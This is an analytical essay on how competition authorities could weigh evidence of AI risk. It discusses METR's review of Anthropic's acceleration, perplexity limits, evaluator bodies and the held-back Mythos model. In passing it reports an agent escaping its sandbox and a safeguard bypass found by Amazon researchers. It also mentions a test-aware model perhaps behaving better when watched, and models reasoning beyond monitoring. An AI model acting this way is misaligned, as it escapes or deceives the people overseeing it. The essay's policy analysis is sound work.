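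In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

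The public wording was accurate, but it left out a doubt that would have changed how readers understood it. The French competition authority objected to the same kind of omission in Novartis's sales documents. An authority could find such a gap by comparing the private and public versions, without any knowledge of machine learning. The omission also made the acceleration look less serious, whereas a company inventing a danger to excuse a slowdown would have exaggerated it.

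In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in its share sale filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

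### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence missing

On 5 November METR published a separate estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

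The public part of the evidence supports a wide range of estimates of how much AI progress has sped up. Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), an outsider who redrew the graph, thought it fitted a single jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

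METR's researchers also disagree among themselves. One of them, Kwa (2026), had estimated in July that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, but he noted that some of his colleagues did not accept his assumptions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

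A competition authority could learn more than METR's readers because it can compel companies to hand over documents and has to protect their trade secrets. Unlike METR when it published, it would not need Anthropic's permission to rely on those documents. But the documents alone would not have answered the question. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain what to make of it.

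### Incidents and forecasts

Incidents are better evidence than tests in one respect, because something has actually gone wrong. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its sandbox. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

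The companies hold the logs of AI incidents, and nobody can rerun an incident exactly. Specialists can often agree on the sequence of events and still disagree about the cause, since a model's escape from its sandbox may reveal a dangerous tendency in the model or merely a badly built sandbox. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office but exempts the reports from its public records law, so a competition authority would have to ask the company or the state for the reports.

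Forecasts are easier to obtain than other evidence of AI risk, but harder to test. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A different group, asked only about such disasters caused by people losing control of AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower risk cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the answers depended on the question's wording or on who was asked.

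In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists on AI risk put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while people with a strong record of forecasting other events put it at about 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the estimates may have changed. An American judge applying the Daubert test would ask for the method's error rate, which can't be measured for forecasts of an event that has never happened.

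### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a shared measure of progress that companies could calculate in the same way. A language model reads text in units called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely options.

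Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as its developer wants. Perplexity therefore gives an early reading, before reinforcement learning adds its own risks. A model also cannot easily reach the best possible perplexity, as it can reach the top score on a test.

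Laws in California and New York use a different measure, the amount of computing used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that were the most capable of their time, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The amount of computing is a poor basis for a limit because it misses some leading models.

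Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A commenter, gw (2026), offered a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once.

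Combined test scores show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that this can raise their scores while perplexity barely changes.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, based a proposal on the measure on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

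### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief scientist answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures, welcomed the idea of shared measures and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models by the loss OpenAI published and their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

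| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also argued that loss is easy to game. A company facing a limit would want its loss to look high, and it could change the last steps of pretraining, or train partly towards another objective, without harming the finished product. Customers never see the loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by raising it. But to score low on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor could discover the lie. The researcher Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives every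 Z a probability of zero, but it may still be very capable.

The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic put four models through the same later training and scored their misbehaviour in automated tests. The misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this result preliminary, and the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason.

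OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down where people could monitor it. Kaplan accepted that there is evidence for this. The two companies disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous, and each has a commercial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stage of training, which a perplexity limit would not restrict. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January.

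Outsiders can test part of the dispute. Ivanov measured perplexity for 19 models with public weights and found that, at a fixed perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best public-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov cautions it may not, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Others can repeat this work because Ivanov published the code. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own private data, so outsiders cannot repeat their measurements, and the two companies' figures are not comparable.

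### Who could advise an authority

Governments have set up several bodies that test AI models, and the companies have let in some evaluators of their own.

| Adviser | Legal powers over developers | Access | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Models that companies agree to share, sometimes before release | Belongs to the ministry that also promotes the AI industry |
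| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | Models shared under voluntary agreements | Belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Models covered by the EU's AI Act | Belongs to the Commission, which is also a competition authority |
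| Evaluators inside companies, such as METR | None beyond their agreements | Internal data and interviews with staff | METR takes no payment, but accepts free use of models |

The British institute and the CMA would complement each other, because the CMA can compel a company to produce evidence and the institute has people who can interpret it. The American pairing could work the same way, though a government that wants its companies to lead may not welcome advice that they are dangerous. The AI Office has the strongest formal powers. It is part of the Commission, which makes consultation easy but also means that one institution would both supply the technical advice and decide the case.

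Legal powers do not guarantee access to an American model. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to an earlier version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*).

The advisers are also less separate than they appear in the table. METR works with the British institute, gives technical help to the AI Office and belongs to a consortium run by the American institute's parent agency. An authority that consulted all of them might get much the same opinion several times.

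In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI has made agreements with four organisations, including METR, and can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both arrangements give outsiders access that no competition authority has had. The CMA's arrangement with Google over advertising cookies shows how to improve them. Its technical expert worked for a trustee that reported to the CMA. Evaluators who reported to an authority could give it the evidence that the companies redact.

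### Testing a perplexity limit

Suppose the leading developers agreed on a perplexity limit and asked an authority to accept it. Their evidence of the risk would have to concern future models, since METR rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low. Perplexity would not show at what point models become dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. The authority would need some other reason to believe that models become dangerous at the agreed level, and neither OpenAI nor anyone else has given one.

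If Ivanov's estimate is roughly right, the limit would probably reduce the risk by slowing progress, but by less than it appears to. If Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, the limit might increase the risk. An adviser could narrow this disagreement by training smaller models with and without a cap on pretraining and comparing how they behave. That would take months, and the results might not hold for the largest models.

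Competition officials could contribute most by assessing less restrictive alternatives, such as each company pausing on its own. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI's September pause was also its own decision, taken "at a real competitive cost". Economists can measure that cost from sales, customer losses and the release dates of rival models. A company that loses little by pausing does not need an agreement with its competitors, but the case for acting together is much stronger if it loses a great deal.

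The wording of the proposal also matters. Kaplan describes developers as adopting common limits individually, whereas Altman and Brockman want the companies to agree on them. A company that sets and publishes its own limit doesn't restrain anyone else, though competitors who follow one another's announcements closely enough may still be accused of collusion. The companies would also have to reveal some information about unreleased products. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

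An authority should check whether the companies apply the limit to the models they use internally. OpenAI has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model. Anthropic's best internal model has a loss of 0.225 on its own scale, against 0.237 for its best public one. A limit that applied only to products on sale would restrict what customers can buy but let the companies use stronger models for research, where Amodei and others see the greatest danger. Officials could also check whether the proposed limit lay just beyond one company's best model but short of what a competitor planned to build.

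### The models that Anthropic held back

A single company can also limit access to its own model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. According to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every leading operating system and browser. Anthropic instead gave the model to a group of technology and security companies, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

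In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a related model with safeguards, and kept the more capable Mythos 5 for selected users. On 12 June the US government made Anthropic cut off access to both. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) gives the company's explanation, that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also sells competing models, which is a reason to check its finding but not to dismiss it. Two weeks later the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US allows limited access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Soon afterwards it lifted the controls on both models.

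No competition authority appears to have examined either Anthropic's restriction or the government's. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before deciding whether the collaborations were a problem.

ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, has set out a case against Glasswing, in which about 40 powerful companies share technical information in private and can secure their products before their rivals can. It suggests that the group might count as a joint refusal to deal, which American courts sometimes condemn without a full inquiry. That goes further than the public facts support, because Anthropic chose whom to admit. The accusation would be stronger if members had helped to keep their own competitors out.

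There is good evidence that the risk was real. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could defeat a well-protected company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks nobody has adequately answered how dangerous these models are. An authority could ask the institute to repeat the test against a defended network.

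Keeping the model from the public denied it to attackers, but also to most defenders. Security leaders made this complaint about the government's export controls (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*), and it applies equally to a hospital or small software company outside Glasswing. The restriction protects people only until another developer releases a model as good at hacking. A short restriction, during which Glasswing members repair widely used software, is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent one.

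Anthropic could have reached the same goal with less harm to competition by publishing its admission criteria and admitting any company that met them, including competitors of existing members. An outside body could check applicants' security, as the FDA checks generic makers' studies. Another option is to remove dangerous material from training, as Moonshot did, but its 81% score suggests this would leave most of the hacking ability in place.

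Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, about two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public. Fable 5's safeguards are a reasonable explanation, though the Amazon finding showed that they had a flaw. Anthropic also limited developers' use of Fable 5 to build competing AI models, which has no obvious connection with preventing cyberattacks. An authority could question the company about that restriction first, because judging it would take little knowledge of hacking.
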